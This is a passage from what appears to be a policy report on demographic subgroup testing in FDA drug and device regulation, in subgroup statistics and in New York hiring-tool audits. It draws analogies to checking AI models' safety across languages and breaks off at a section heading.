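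The 6% figure also depends on the statistical test. Black people are about 13.7% of the US population. A trial of 100 people with 8 Black participants would pass, because chance could easily explain a gap of that size, but a trial of 1,000 people with 80 Black participants would fail, even though the share is the same. The Snapshots did not give the size of individual trials before 2022, so the test gives only a rough result for any one earlier trial. Other evidence also supports the broad finding. *A Non-Representative Sample*, by Andrawes, Schaible and Ronnebaum, looked at 297 approvals from 2017 to 2022 and found that the median trial population was 4% Black, 5% Asian and 8% Hispanic.

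### Why matching the population is a disputed goal

Most of these trials were international. Companies commonly run one large trial in many countries and submit the results to several regulators at once. The median share of participants based in the United States rose from 33% for drugs approved in 2017 to 47% in 2020, then fell to 25% in 2023.

Suppose a trial enrols 600 people, 150 of them at American sites. To match the US population, it needs about 82 Black participants. If the sites in other countries enrol no Black patients, 55% of the American participants would have to be Black. The company could instead open sites in Africa, but a Black patient in Nigeria may differ from a Black patient in Chicago in ancestry, other illnesses and medical care. The trial would then match the US population without providing much more evidence about Black Americans.

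Moving trials to the United States would not solve the problem either. In trials run entirely there, the average share of Black participants was 17.7%, above their share of the population, but the average Asian share was only 2.3%, well below theirs. Other countries also have an equal claim to relevant evidence. If regulators in Japan, Brazil and the United States each insisted that the whole trial mirror their own population, no single trial could satisfy them all.

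The FDA's draft guidance dealt with only part of this. It required goals for the entire international trial, not just its American sites, while acknowledging that racial categories do not translate exactly across countries. AI developers have an easier task because they can add 500 Swahili prompts to a test without removing any Hindi ones, and report the two languages separately.

The general population is also the wrong comparison for many diseases. Sickle-cell disease mostly affects Black people in the United States, so a trial that mirrored the census would have to recruit mostly from groups in which the disease is rare. FDORA's approach, which starts from people with the disease, handles this better than the measure behind the 6% figure. Some trials that Zaaijer and Groen counted as unrepresentative may have matched the patient population well, and some they counted as representative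 may not have.

A trial of 400 people that mirrored the US population would include only about 55 Black participants, which may be too few to study as a group. To find out whether a drug works differently in a group, a company needs to enrol more people from that group than its share of patients, but it needs a proportional mix to get an average result that holds for all US patients. The FDA wanted the plans to serve both purposes, but one set of enrolment goals can't always do so.

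### Arguments for and against the plans

Supporters of the plans can argue that softer rules have not worked well enough. BioPharm International's *Clinical trial diversity continues to face challenges* described progress towards representative trials, after years of guidance and encouragement, as "difficult and uneven, at best" and the plans as a "stick". Supporters can also argue that companies should plan recruitment early. A company that does this before it chooses its sites can put some of them where patients from underrepresented groups live. If it notices later that a group is underrepresented, it has to extend the trial or run another one. Bloomberg Law's *Diversity in Clinical Trials at FDA Gets a Boost From New Law* (2023) describes avoiding that delay and expense as part of the idea behind the law.

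Another argument is biological. Zaaijer and Groen give the example of a variant of CYP3A4, a gene that helps the body break down many common drugs. About 76% of people with African ancestry carry the variant, compared with about 3% of people with European ancestry, and people with two copies process some drugs more slowly. A trial with almost no Black participants could easily miss this effect, which would disadvantage white carriers as well as Black ones.

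The duty to submit plans never began, so it is hard to say whether they would have changed who enrols. Zaaijer and Groen offer indirect evidence from drugs with a "breakthrough" designation, whose makers consult the FDA earlier and more often. Among trials of rare-disease drugs, 63% of those with the designation had too few Black participants, compared with 78% of those without it. They suggest that early planning made the difference. But among trials of drugs that qualified for priority review, 69% of those with the designation had too few Hispanic participants, compared with 55% of those without it. Breakthrough drugs differ from others in many ways besides planning, so these comparisons only weakly support the plans. Zaaijer and Groen also count 91 plans that companies submitted voluntarily, mostly for cancer drugs, but do not report whether enrolment in those trials improved.

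The main practical objection to the plans is their cost. The FDA's suggestions for meeting the goals include paying for patients' transport, arranging care for their dependants, offering visits at flexible hours and working with community groups over a long period. FDORA provides no money for this. The expense might strain a small company with one drug, though large companies may hardly notice it. Recruitment could also take longer, which would delay useful drugs for every patient, including those in the groups the plans are meant to help. A company that missed its goals could still apply for approval, which limits the expense and delay. It also limits what the plans could achieve, because a company in a hurry could explain why it had fallen short and apply anyway.

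Critics also object to the categories, which are much the same as NIH's. "Asian", for example, puts people of Chinese and Indian descent in one group, so it is an imprecise guide to their genes. Zaaijer and Groen accept this criticism. They would eventually like trials to recruit by genetic profile, but researchers have not yet identified many of the relevant variants, and few trials sequence their participants. Until then, they think trials can use race and ethnicity as a stand-in.

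For some drugs, choosing trial participants by liver or kidney health is a better option than choosing them by race. These organs clear most drugs from the body, so damage to them can directly affect the right dose, whatever the patient's race. The December 2025 guidance drops the Diversity Action Plans, but it may be an improvement in encouraging companies to enrol people with such damage. AI testers face a similar choice between varying the language of prompts and varying the nationality of users. Language can affect a model's answer directly, while nationality may matter only through the language or subject of the question.

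Neither the old nor the new guidance explains what to do with the results. King & Spalding complains that the FDA has not said how it will decide whether an apparent difference between groups is meaningful or just "the play of chance".

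## Required drug studies in children

The FDA's rules on sex, race and ethnicity mostly concern who joins a trial that the company would run anyway. But since 2003, the agency has also been able to require companies to study many new drugs in children. The results must go on the drug's label, the official prescribing information for doctors. These studies, and others that companies ran in return for a reward, have led to changes in more than 1,300 labels. However, companies finish many of the required studies years late or not at all.

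### Why children need their own studies

Children's deaths prompted some of the first US drug laws. The FDA's *Advancing Medicines for Children* (2025) recounts that Congress began regulating biological products in 1902, after contaminated antitoxins killed 22 children. In 1938, after a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, many of them children, Congress required drugs to be safe before they went on sale.

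Even so, companies seldom tested new drugs in children. Young children can't give informed consent, and many parents and researchers were reluctant to expose them to an unproven drug. Most diseases also affect fewer children than adults, so recruiting for trials takes longer and companies earn less from the drug. In 1979 the FDA began to require trials in children before a company could put instructions for children on a label. A company could avoid the expense by leaving those instructions off, and doctors could still legally prescribe the drug to children. According to the FDA, before 1997 more than 80% of approved drugs had no information specific to children on their labels.

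Without such information, a doctor might scale down the adult dose by weight. This can give a child far too much or too little, because the organs that clear drugs don't mature in proportion to weight. Newborns' livers break down some drugs very slowly, and in the 1950s some babies died after doctors gave them doses of the antibiotic chloramphenicol that their bodies could not clear.

Scaling the adult dose by weight can cause the opposite problem with gabapentin, an epilepsy drug. The usual adult dose is 900 to 1,800 mg a day, or about 13 to 26 mg per kilogram for someone who weighs 70 kg. At that rate, a three-year-old who weighs 15 kg would get about 190 to 390 mg a day. But children under five clear gabapentin faster for their weight than adults do, and the recommended daily dose at age three is 40 mg per kilogram, or 600 mg for this child. Scaling by weight would give only a third to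 two-thirds of the recommended dose, perhaps too little to prevent seizures.

### From encouragement to a legal duty

In 1994 the FDA tried to encourage more labelling for children by making it easier for companies to use adult trials as part of the evidence, but it did not require new studies. In 1997 Congress added a reward known as pediatric exclusivity. If a company carries out the studies described in a written request from the FDA, it gets six more months in which no generic copy of the drug can go on sale.

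In December 1998 the FDA issued its Pediatric Rule, which made studies in children compulsory for a new product if a substantial number of children, about 50,000, were likely to use it, or if it might offer them a meaningful benefit over existing treatments. In October 2002 a federal court in Washington struck the rule down because Congress had not given the FDA the power to make it. An AI regulator that required language tests under a general safety power might lose in court for the same reason.

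In December 2003, Congress gave the FDA the power it had lacked to require studies in children, through the Pediatric Research Equity Act (PREA). Karst (2026) explains in *The Dark Side of PREA* that the duty applies when a company seeks approval for a new active ingredient, use, dosage form, dosing schedule or way of taking a drug. Congress made both the duty and the reward permanent in 2012.

| | Reward (since 1997) | Duty (since 2003) |
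|---|---|---|
| Company's choice | May decline the FDA's request | Must do the studies unless the FDA waives them |
| Benefit to the company | Six more months without generic competition | None |
| Uses the FDA can ask about | Any use of the active ingredient that might help children | Only the use approved for adults |
| Drugs for rare diseases | Included | Exempt, apart from some cancer drugs |
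| Results on the label | Yes, even if negative or inconclusive | Yes, even if negative or inconclusive |

The duty sets a minimum, and the reward lets the FDA request studies it cannot order. For example, it could ask a company to test an adult heart drug for a different condition that occurs mainly in children. The same studies can both satisfy the duty and earn the reward.

### How the FDA limits the burden

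The FDA can waive the requirement where studies in children would make little sense, and it keeps a list of diseases for which it does so automatically. It can also defer the studies so that adults don't have to wait for a drug that is ready for them. As codified in *§ 355c* of the U.S. Code, the law requires a company seeking a deferral to justify the delay and submit a study plan, a timeline and evidence that it is working as quickly as it can.

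Companies now routinely defer studies in children until after approval. Healio's *Half of newly approved drugs exempt from pediatric testing* (2024) reports that only 10% of 323 drugs approved from 2015 to 2021 had completed testing in children before approval. Once a drug is on sale, the company has less reason to finish the pediatric studies quickly. It may also have more trouble recruiting, because parents can get the drug from a doctor without entering their child in a trial.

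Another way to reduce the burden is extrapolation, which means using adult results as evidence about children. If the disease and its response to the drug are similar enough in adults and children, the FDA may accept adult trials as proof that the drug works in children. Researchers then look for a dose that gives children the blood levels that worked in adults, and check for side effects. This takes far fewer children than a full trial. In 2026 the FDA approved insulin icodec, a long-acting insulin, for children aged 10 and over with type 2 diabetes. According to Contemporary Pediatrics' *FDA updates in pediatric care* (2026), the agency relied on adult trials and a study that gave children a single dose.

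Extrapolation can go wrong when the assumed similarity is false. The FDA's examples of label changes include another diabetes drug, which new studies did not prove to improve children's blood sugar. About half of the studies the FDA requires still test whether the drug works, not only its dose or safety. An AI developer could save money in the same way by running a short check in Norwegian, but it would first need evidence that the model had behaved almost identically in Swedish and Danish.

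### What the studies changed

The FDA counted 1,313 label changes between 1998 and 2024 that came from studies in children. The duty alone accounted for 838 of them (64%), the reward alone for 261 (20%), and the two together for 132 (10%). The rest came from the 1998 rule and a government programme for older drugs. At the FDA's *Interested Parties Meeting* (2025), Dionna Green, who heads the agency's Office of Pediatric Therapeutics, concluded that the duty was driving drug development for children much more than the reward was.

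FDA's *Pediatric Labeling Changes* explains that the total may count one product several times, for instance when a company studies teenagers first and younger children later. The total also combines very different findings, from a new approval to a warning against use.

FDA's *Annual Pediatric Labeling Changes Summary Through 2021* reports 77 label changes from 2007 to 2021 that followed studies done under the reward. Of these, 32 extended the drug's use to younger patients and 20 added safety information. Only one was classed as a specific change of dose, although a label that covers a new age group normally includes a dose for it. The most common result, in 39 cases, was a statement that safety and effectiveness in children were "not established". A drug can get this label because it failed in a trial or because the trial was inconclusive, so the drug was not necessarily shown to be ineffective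 in all 39 cases. Either way, doctors learned that they could not rely on the adult results.

Negative findings are rarer among the required studies. McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, followed new drugs approved from 2011 to 2023. By the end of 2024, required studies had changed the labels of 64 drugs. Forty-five gained their first approval for children, 12 gained approval for a wider age range, and 7 received a statement that the studies had not shown the drug to be safe and effective in children. Those statements took an average of 8.3 years to appear, compared with 5.7 years for first approvals for children. Seven drugs is a small sample, and public records don't explain the delay. But if a drug doesn't work in children, doctors may prescribe it to them for years before its label reflects that.

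### Late studies and weak penalties

McGonigle and colleagues found that 222 of the required studies were due by the end of 2024. Companies had completed 122 of them (55%), but only 54 (24%) by the original deadline. More than half had their deadlines extended, by an average of 2.9 years. Ten years after a drug's approval, companies should have finished 92% of the studies but had finished about 60%. They completed 71% of the studies that measured how children's bodies handle a drug, but only 47% of those that tested whether it worked.

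FDA's *Pediatric Study Progress* gives a better on-time rate, 59%, for studies due since September 2007. Companies completed 481 of these on time and missed the deadline for 341. The FDA includes more kinds of approval and doesn't specify whether a study that meets an extended deadline counts as on time. If it does count, that would explain much of the gap. The original deadline is more informative for a doctor who needs to know the right dose for a child.

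Some required studies never take place. In 2015 the FDA approved rolapitant, a drug for nausea caused by chemotherapy, and required two studies in children. It modified the requirements in 2019 and dropped them in 2020 without replacing them or giving a public explanation. The decision may have been sensible, since a study can become impractical or pointless, but outsiders can't tell whether it was.

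For years, the FDA's main penalty for a company that was late with a required study in children was embarrassment. It sent the company a letter, gave it 45 days to respond, and published the letter and the response. It could also treat the drug as misbranded and ask a court to stop its sale or seize it, but it could not fine the company or withdraw the drug's approval over the missing study. A regulator would be reluctant to take a useful adult drug off the market over a late study in children.

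The FDA's public list, *Non-Compliance Letters*, has 207 entries, the latest from August 2026. The FDA often grants more time after sending a letter, as it did in four of the nine cases from January to April 2026. Two of the other companies did not reply. Anjali Deshmukh, who spoke for the American Academy of Pediatrics at the FDA's 2025 meeting, said that nearly half of the studies named in letters from 2015 to 2023 were still delayed.

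Congress strengthened the penalties on February 3, 2026. The FDA can now seek fines, and in principle prison sentences, if a company has shown "a lack of due diligence". A company that tried to recruit enough children and failed should be safe. The FDA must first send the company a letter and consider its response, and it can't penalise a company over a drug that is no longer on sale. It must also list any penalties in its regular reports to Congress, so it will be easier to see whether the agency uses the new power.

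Karst, a lawyer who writes for a blog about FDA law, objects that studies in children can make a profitable drug unprofitable and that the company must still do them even if the drug sells badly. Karst also points out that generic drugs are exempt, so a company might keep selling its drug without the studies by winning approval for a generic copy and giving up the original approval. Karst knows of no company that has done this.

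### Does the reward pay too much?

Critics argue that exclusivity overpays companies and steers research towards drugs that are already profitable. Suppose the studies cost $20 million, and generic copies would take 80% of a drug's sales. If the drug earns $1 billion a year, six more months without generics would bring in about $400 million. If it earns $20 million a year, the same extension would bring in $8 million, less than the studies cost. The payment depends on how well the drug sells, mostly to adults, rather than how much children need the research. Patients and insurers bear the cost because they wait longer for cheaper copies.

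Real returns vary about as widely. In a 2007 JAMA paper, Jennifer Li and colleagues estimated that returns for nine drugs ranged from a loss of about $9 million to a gain of about $508 million.

The criticism of the price is therefore largely right. A payment tied to the cost of the studies could have funded much of the same research for less, though Congress would have had to find the money in the federal budget. But a company receives the reward even if the drug fails in children, so it has little reason to avoid a study that might produce bad results. The 39 "not established" labels are consistent with this.

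The criticism about which drugs get studied is weaker now than before 2003, because the duty applies to a new drug even if it earns little. But neither law does much to get old drugs studied once they have generic competition, because their makers have no exclusivity left to extend. NIH pays for some studies of these drugs. According to Deshmukh, its programme has never had dedicated funding, and its budget of about $25 million a year has been too small for trials that test whether a drug works.

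Drugs for rare diseases are a larger gap. They made up 52% of new drugs approved in 2024, and most are exempt from the duty to study drugs in children, although many rare diseases affect children. The FDA can offer manufacturers the reward for doing these studies, but they can decline it. Deshmukh urged the agency to use its existing power to end the exemption by regulation.

### What made the results usable

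Researchers usually have a biological reason to expect that a drug will act differently in children. They know roughly when the liver and kidneys mature, so they can choose age groups in advance and predict whether each will need more or less of a drug. A category such as "Asian" offers much less guidance. AI testers might have a comparable reason to expect a difference for a language with too little training text.

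Congress applied this logic to cancer drugs in 2017. Children rarely get the common adult cancers, so the FDA had often waived pediatric studies of drugs for those cancers. Since August 2020, a company with a new drug for an adult cancer has had to study it in children if the drug acts on a molecule that also drives a childhood cancer. Companies had planned 73 studies under this rule by June 2025, and the FDA calculates that it could have required only 14 of them before the rule.

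A dedicated study also provides much better evidence than adding a few teenagers to an adult trial, which would not show how the drug affects toddlers. Researchers planning a study for children can recruit enough of them in each age group, adjust the dose and measure outcomes that matter at that age.

Doctors can also act on the results when the label gives a new dose, a lower age limit or a statement that the drug is not established in children. The Diversity Action Plans, by contrast, would have produced enrolment goals without requiring any change to how doctors use a drug. A coverage requirement for AI models could follow the example of drug labels by making developers list the languages in which they have shown a model to be safe and mark the rest "not established".

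## When results by subgroup corrected medicine and when they misled

Comparing groups of patients can show that a dose or device is wrong for some of them, but it can also produce false differences. In 2013 the FDA halved the recommended dose of a common sleeping pill for women, based on data comparing levels of the drug in men's and women's blood. In 2020 a comparison by race showed that a standard oxygen monitor was missing dangerously low oxygen levels in Black patients. However, one of the largest heart trials of the 1980s seemed to show that aspirin doesn't work for people born under Gemini or Libra. A coverage requirement would produce many more comparisons between groups, so its value depends partly on whether people can tell real differences from false ones.

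### A lower dose of zolpidem for women

In 2011, about 9 million Americans took zolpidem, best known as Ambien, and 63% of them were women. The label recommended the same dose for both sexes. The FDA became concerned that some patients still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to make driving dangerous, a level it put at about 50 nanograms per millilitre. The FDA's *Risk of next-morning impairment after use of insomnia drugs* (2013) gives the share of patients above that level eight hours after a dose.

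| Dose | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mg, standard | 15% | 3% |
| 12.5 mg, extended release | 33% | 25% |
| 6.25 mg, extended release | 15% | 5% |

The first row comes from trials with about 250 women and 250 men, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The FDA told manufacturers to halve the recommended dose for women, to 5 mg for the standard pill and 6.25 mg for the extended-release one. It also wanted labels to suggest that doctors consider the lower dose for men. Under the label the FDA approved later that year, doctors can raise the dose for either sex if the lower one doesn't work.

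*Making a 'sex-difference fact'* (Zhao, DiMarco and colleagues, 2023) traces the decision to a dispute over another product. The FDA had twice refused to let a company sell Intermezzo, a low dose of zolpidem for people who wake in the middle of the night, because of worries about driving. The company had tested 20 men and 20 women on a highway driving task. It found no clinically significant impairment four hours after the dose and no difference between the sexes, although one woman, the lightest person in the study, fell asleep while driving.

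The company argued that body weight accounted for most of the difference in blood levels. Women cleared the drug significantly more slowly in three of five studies, but the difference was not significant in any of them after adjusting for weight. The FDA replied that weight alone did not predict how quickly a person clears zolpidem. With approval at risk, the company offered to halve the dose for women and supported the offer with a new analysis of old data. The FDA accepted in November 2011, then applied similar reasoning to Ambien.

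*Zolpidem and Gender* (2019) also concludes that the evidence did not justify the lower dose, but it disagrees about body weight. It found that women cleared the drug 35% more slowly than men on average and that weight did not explain the difference. Its main objection is that road tests found no impairment in either sex eight hours after a 10 mg dose. It also warns that the lower dose may leave some women's insomnia untreated. Its figures suggest that halving the dose is too large a cut. Clearing a drug 35% more slowly means about 54% more exposure from the same pill, so on half the dose the average woman would get about 77% of the average man's exposure on the full dose. But the FDA was worried about the minority of women with the highest drug levels, and an average is a poor guide to their exposure.

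There is little data on actual harm. Rios and colleagues reviewed the records of 435 women who took zolpidem and attended a Mayo Clinic sleep centre in 2024. Falls, cognitive problems or abnormal behaviour during sleep affected 11.4% of those who had taken more than the recommended dose and 10.9% of the others. This is weak evidence that the higher dose is safe, because heavier women were more likely to receive it and the study did not count car crashes.

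Canada followed the FDA, but the European regulator found the data insufficient and did not change its advice. *Advancing evidence-based regulation*, a statement backed by two US societies for research on women's health and sex differences, cites the case as good labelling. But *Three maxims for countering sex essentialism in scientific research* (Boulicault, Gompers and colleagues, 2025) cites it as researchers mistaking an effect of body weight for an effect of sex. The difference in blood levels is real, and starting women on a lower dose was a reasonable precaution. It is much less clear that the change prevented any crashes, or that sex was the best trait to base the dose on. A lower starting dose for everyone might have reduced the risk just as well, since the FDA already thought 5 mg would be enough for many men.

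### Pulse oximeters and dark skin

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger, shines light through it, and estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying from the light that gets through. Doctors rely on it to decide who needs extra oxygen. Testing blood from an artery is more accurate, but slower and painful.

In 2020, researchers at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with blood tests taken within ten minutes of each other in hospital patients. They looked for cases where the oximeter showed a reassuring 92% to 96% but the blood test showed less than 88%, which is dangerously low. At their own hospital this happened in 11.7% of readings from Black patients and 3.6% of readings from white patients. In older records from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. Black patients were about three times as likely to have low oxygen that the device missed.

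The study used patients' self-reported race instead of measuring their skin colour, and it left out anyone whose doctor had not ordered a blood test. Even so, the finding is convincing. The gap appeared in two separate sets of patients, with more than 48,000 pairs of readings in total, and adjusting for age, sex and circulation barely changed it at the Michigan hospital. Skin pigment also absorbs some of the light, which is a plausible physical cause. The error matters for treatment because hospital records link hidden low oxygen to more organ failure and more deaths.

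Gaikwad points out that researchers had documented pulse oximeters' inaccuracy on dark skin in 2005 without prompting a fix. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* reports that the first accounts of the problem are nearly 40 years old. In 2013 the FDA recommended that manufacturers include people with dark skin in their tests, but it asked for only two such people or 15% of participants, whichever was larger. Two people are far too few to reveal an average error of a few percentage points. Many companies may not have done even that much. Sleep Review describes a study of the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears an oximeter for sale. Only 25% of those since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the guidance.

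The FDA warned doctors and patients about the problem in February 2021, then commissioned hospital studies and convened two expert panels. It proposed new tests in January 2025, after missing a target that MedTech Dive reports was fiscal 2024. The FDA's draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), would have a company test its device on at least 150 healthy volunteers while lowering their oxygen under controlled conditions. At least a quarter of the volunteers would come from each of three bands on a ten-shade scale of skin tone. The device would pass only if its overall error was small and its average error differed between bands by no more than 1.5 percentage points when blood oxygen was above 85%, and no more than 3.5 points when it was lower.

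Of the medical rules, this draft comes closest to combining all four duties of coverage. It asks for inclusion, results for each group and enough data to detect a gap, and it limits how large the gap can be. It also sorts people by skin tone, which directly affects the reading, instead of by race. However, like other FDA guidance, it would not be binding even once final.

The FDA has been in no hurry to do so. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the document as "under construction". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that for fiscal 2027 it is on the second-tier list, which the FDA will work through if resources permit. Some manufacturers now advertise accuracy for all patients. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports that Philips advertises a typical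 error of 1.6 percentage points "across diverse skin tones". Because this figure combines all skin tones, it could hide a gap between light and dark skin.

### Aspirin and star signs

The ISIS-2 trial, published in 1988, tested aspirin in 17,187 people who had probably just had a heart attack. Within five weeks, 9.4% of those on aspirin and 11.8% of those on a placebo had died of heart or blood-vessel problems. When the journal's editors asked for results by subgroup, the researchers agreed but added results by star sign as a warning about relying on such results.

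Among patients born under Gemini or Libra, slightly more died on aspirin (11.1%) than on placebo (10.2%). Among everyone else, aspirin cut the death rate from 12.1% to 9.0%. A doctor who acted on this difference would withhold a life-saving drug from about a sixth of patients.

The usual advice is to ignore the separate results and use an interaction test, which checks directly whether the effect differs between the groups. Here that would not have been enough, because the gap between the two sets of star signs is large. If star signs make no difference, a gap this large between two groups chosen in advance would arise by chance in only about 2 trials in 1,000. But nobody had singled out Gemini and Libra in advance. There are 66 ways to pick two signs out of twelve, so chance could produce an equally striking result for some pair in up to about 13% of trials, and more often if the researchers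 could also pick one sign or three.

The star-sign result was obviously absurd, but if the same numbers had appeared for left-handed patients or those with a certain blood type, someone would probably have proposed a biological explanation.

### The arithmetic of comparing groups

Suppose a drug works equally well in everyone, and researchers run 12 independent tests for differences between groups. At the usual 5% significance level, each test has a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist, so the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. For 42 tests, one for each language in a large multilingual evaluation, the chance would be 88%. Researchers can guard against this by requiring stronger evidence from each test, for example by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, but then they will miss more of the real differences.

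It is also a mistake to test the drug separately in men and women and then compare whether each test finds an effect. Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a drug's overall effect. If half the participants are women and the drug works equally well in both sexes, the chance of detecting the effect is only about 51% in each sex. In about half of such trials, the drug will appear to work in one sex but not the other.

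An interaction test avoids this error but needs many more people. Suppose *N* people take part, half of them receive the drug, and the outcome has variance σ² (a measure of how much it varies from person to person). The estimate of the drug's overall effect then has variance 4σ²/*N*. The estimate for a group with half the participants has twice that variance, 8σ²/*N*. Subtracting one such group's estimate from the other's gives the difference between them, and the variances add up to 16σ²/*N*. This is four times the variance for the overall effect, so a trial needs four times as many people to measure the difference as precisely.

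That factor of four applies when the difference between subgroups is as large as the average effect, as with a drug that lowers blood pressure by 15 points in women and 5 in men, for an average of 10 and a difference of 10. If the reductions are 12.5 and 7.5 points, the average is still 10 but the difference is 5. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people, so the factor becomes 16.

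The factor of four rises when the groups are unequal, because the smaller group's result is less precise. If one group makes up a share *p* of the participants, the factor is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)). For a group that is 10% of the trial, this is 1/(0.1 × 0.9), or about 11. The table applies this to a drug whose overall effect a trial of 400 people could detect.

| Difference between groups | Two equal groups | One group is 10% of the trial |
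|---|---|---|
| As large as the average effect | 1,600 people | About 4,400 people |
| Half as large | 6,400 people | About 17,800 people |

Most companies and funders make their trials just large enough to detect the overall effect. A trial of that size will miss most real differences between groups, even if it meets NIH's "valid analysis" rule, and will tend to overestimate those it detects. The oximeter researchers avoided this problem because hospitals had already collected thousands of readings and the gap was very large.

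### BiDil and the missing comparison

BiDil is a pill for heart failure that combines two old generic drugs. Researchers first tested the combination in the 1980s, in men of different races, and in 1997 the FDA rejected the data as inadequate. Researchers then reanalyzed the trials by race and found that the benefit seemed to be concentrated in Black patients.

The company then ran a new trial with 1,050 people with advanced heart failure, all of whom identified as Black. They took either BiDil or a placebo on top of their usual treatment. The trial stopped early because far fewer patients had died on BiDil (6.2%) than on the placebo (10.2%). In June 2005 the FDA approved the drug for Black patients only, the first time it had approved a drug for one race.

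The trial provided good evidence that BiDil saves the lives of Black patients. It could not show that the drug works better in them than in other people, because only Black patients took part. The only evidence for a racial difference came from the older trials, whose designers had not planned the comparison. Some white and Asian patients may have missed out on a useful drug as a result, although doctors could legally prescribe it to them.

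The company had a financial reason to seek approval this way. Its patent on the combination for patients of any race was due to expire in 2007, while a newer patent on its use in Black patients ran until 2020. Zhao and colleagues cite the legal scholar Jonathan Kahn, who sees the approach as an opportunistic way to rescue a rejected drug and secure a monopoly. But heart trials had often enrolled few Black patients, and the Association of Black Cardiologists co-sponsored this one because it addressed a serious disease in a neglected group. Both views can be right, since the trial was worth running but the label implied a difference that the trial had not tested.

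An AI developer could repeat the mistake by testing a model's safety only in Swahili. A poor score might mean that the model handles Swahili badly or that the prompts were hard. The developer would need to run equivalent prompts in English to tell which.

### How many subgroup claims hold up

In a 2017 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Joshua Wallach and colleagues examined 64 randomised trials whose abstracts claimed that a treatment worked differently in some group of patients. They counted 117 such claims, of which only 46 (39%) were supported by a statistically significant interaction test. The others relied on weaker evidence, such as a significant result in one group but not in another.

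Even the 46 better claims had weak support. The researchers had planned only 13 of the analyses in advance, and had adjusted only one for the number of tests they ran. Later studies tried to confirm just five of the 46 claims, and none of the five held up. That is a small sample, and some of the follow-up studies may have been too small to detect a real difference. But no one had properly checked the other 41 claims, which remained in the medical literature.

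If AI developers had to publish results for every group, readers would notice the worst scores, and some of those would be due to chance. A regulator could reduce this problem by asking developers to name the comparisons that matter before they run the tests. Since model tests are much easier to repeat than drug trials, it could also ask developers to retest any surprising gap with new prompts before anyone acts on it.

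### Whether representative trials earn more trust

Including different groups in a trial may also help even if the results don't differ between them, because doctors and patients may be more willing to rely on a result if people like them took part. The economist Marcella Alsan and colleagues tested this in *Representation and Extrapolation* (2024).

In one experiment, 137 doctors each rated eight fictional diabetes drugs. The researchers randomly varied how well each drug had worked and what share of its trial participants were Black. Doctors who treated Black patients were more willing to prescribe a drug if a larger share of its trial participants were Black. The researchers estimated that the effect was large enough to close the existing racial gap in prescriptions of new medicines.

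In a second experiment, people with high blood pressure read about a drug trial in which either 15% or less than 1% of the participants were Black. Black patients put more weight on the results when the trial was more representative, which narrowed the gap between Black and white patients' confidence that the drug would work as described. Both experiments measured what people said, so real prescriptions might change less.

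This extra trust is valuable if the drug works equally well in everyone, because more Black patients will take something that helps them, but it could be misplaced if the drug doesn't. When 15% of a trial's participants are Black, detecting a racial difference as large as the drug's average effect takes about eight times as many people as detecting the effect itself. A Kenyan hospital choosing an AI model could face the same problem. Its doctors might reasonably prefer a model whose developer had tested it in Swahili, but they could end up trusting it because of a 50-prompt test that reveals little about whether it is safe.

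## Demographic testing of hiring software and face recognition

Two US programmes have tested software by demographic group for years. New York City requires employers that screen job applicants with automated tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Few employers have published one, and outsiders can't tell how many of the others have broken the law. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, tests face recognition software on its own photographs and publishes each developer's results. It has tested hundreds of algorithms on the same tasks, but developers take part voluntarily and face no penalty for a bad result.

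### How a New York bias audit works

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool", such as software that ranks CVs, unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, defined in the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and divides it by the highest group's rate. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

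| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 300 | 120 | 40% | 0.80 |
| White women | 300 | 150 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.60 |

The tool selects 42.5% of men and 45% of women, so the impact ratio for men is 0.94. It selects 45% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.89. But it selects Black women at only 60% of the rate of the most successful groups. Auditing sex and race separately would miss this disparity because neither ratio looks alarming.

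Some tools give each applicant a score instead of selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a gap among the highest scorers. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00, even if the employer interviews only the top tenth and all of them are men.

The ratios are unstable for small groups. In one of DCWP's worked examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the exclusion and still publish the group's size and selection rate.

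The 2% rule is a poor fix, because the reliability of a rate depends on the number of people in the group, not on their share of the total. In an audit of a million applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 19,000. In DCWP's other example, which has only 168 people, the auditor must include four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men because they make up 2.4%. Three of the four scored above the median, tying for the highest rate of any group. If the fourth had too, every other group's ratio would have fallen by a quarter.

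The law also sets no minimum ratio. Federal guidelines on employee selection generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, a test known as the four-fifths rule. New York adopted the calculation without the threshold. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law imposes no obligations on an employer whose audit finds a disparity. The employer in the invented example could publish its ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might cite the figure in a lawsuit under other laws.

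Even a perfect ratio would not show that the tool picks applicants who would do the job well, because the audit measures only who advances. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.00 for every large group.

### Why a missing audit is hard to interpret

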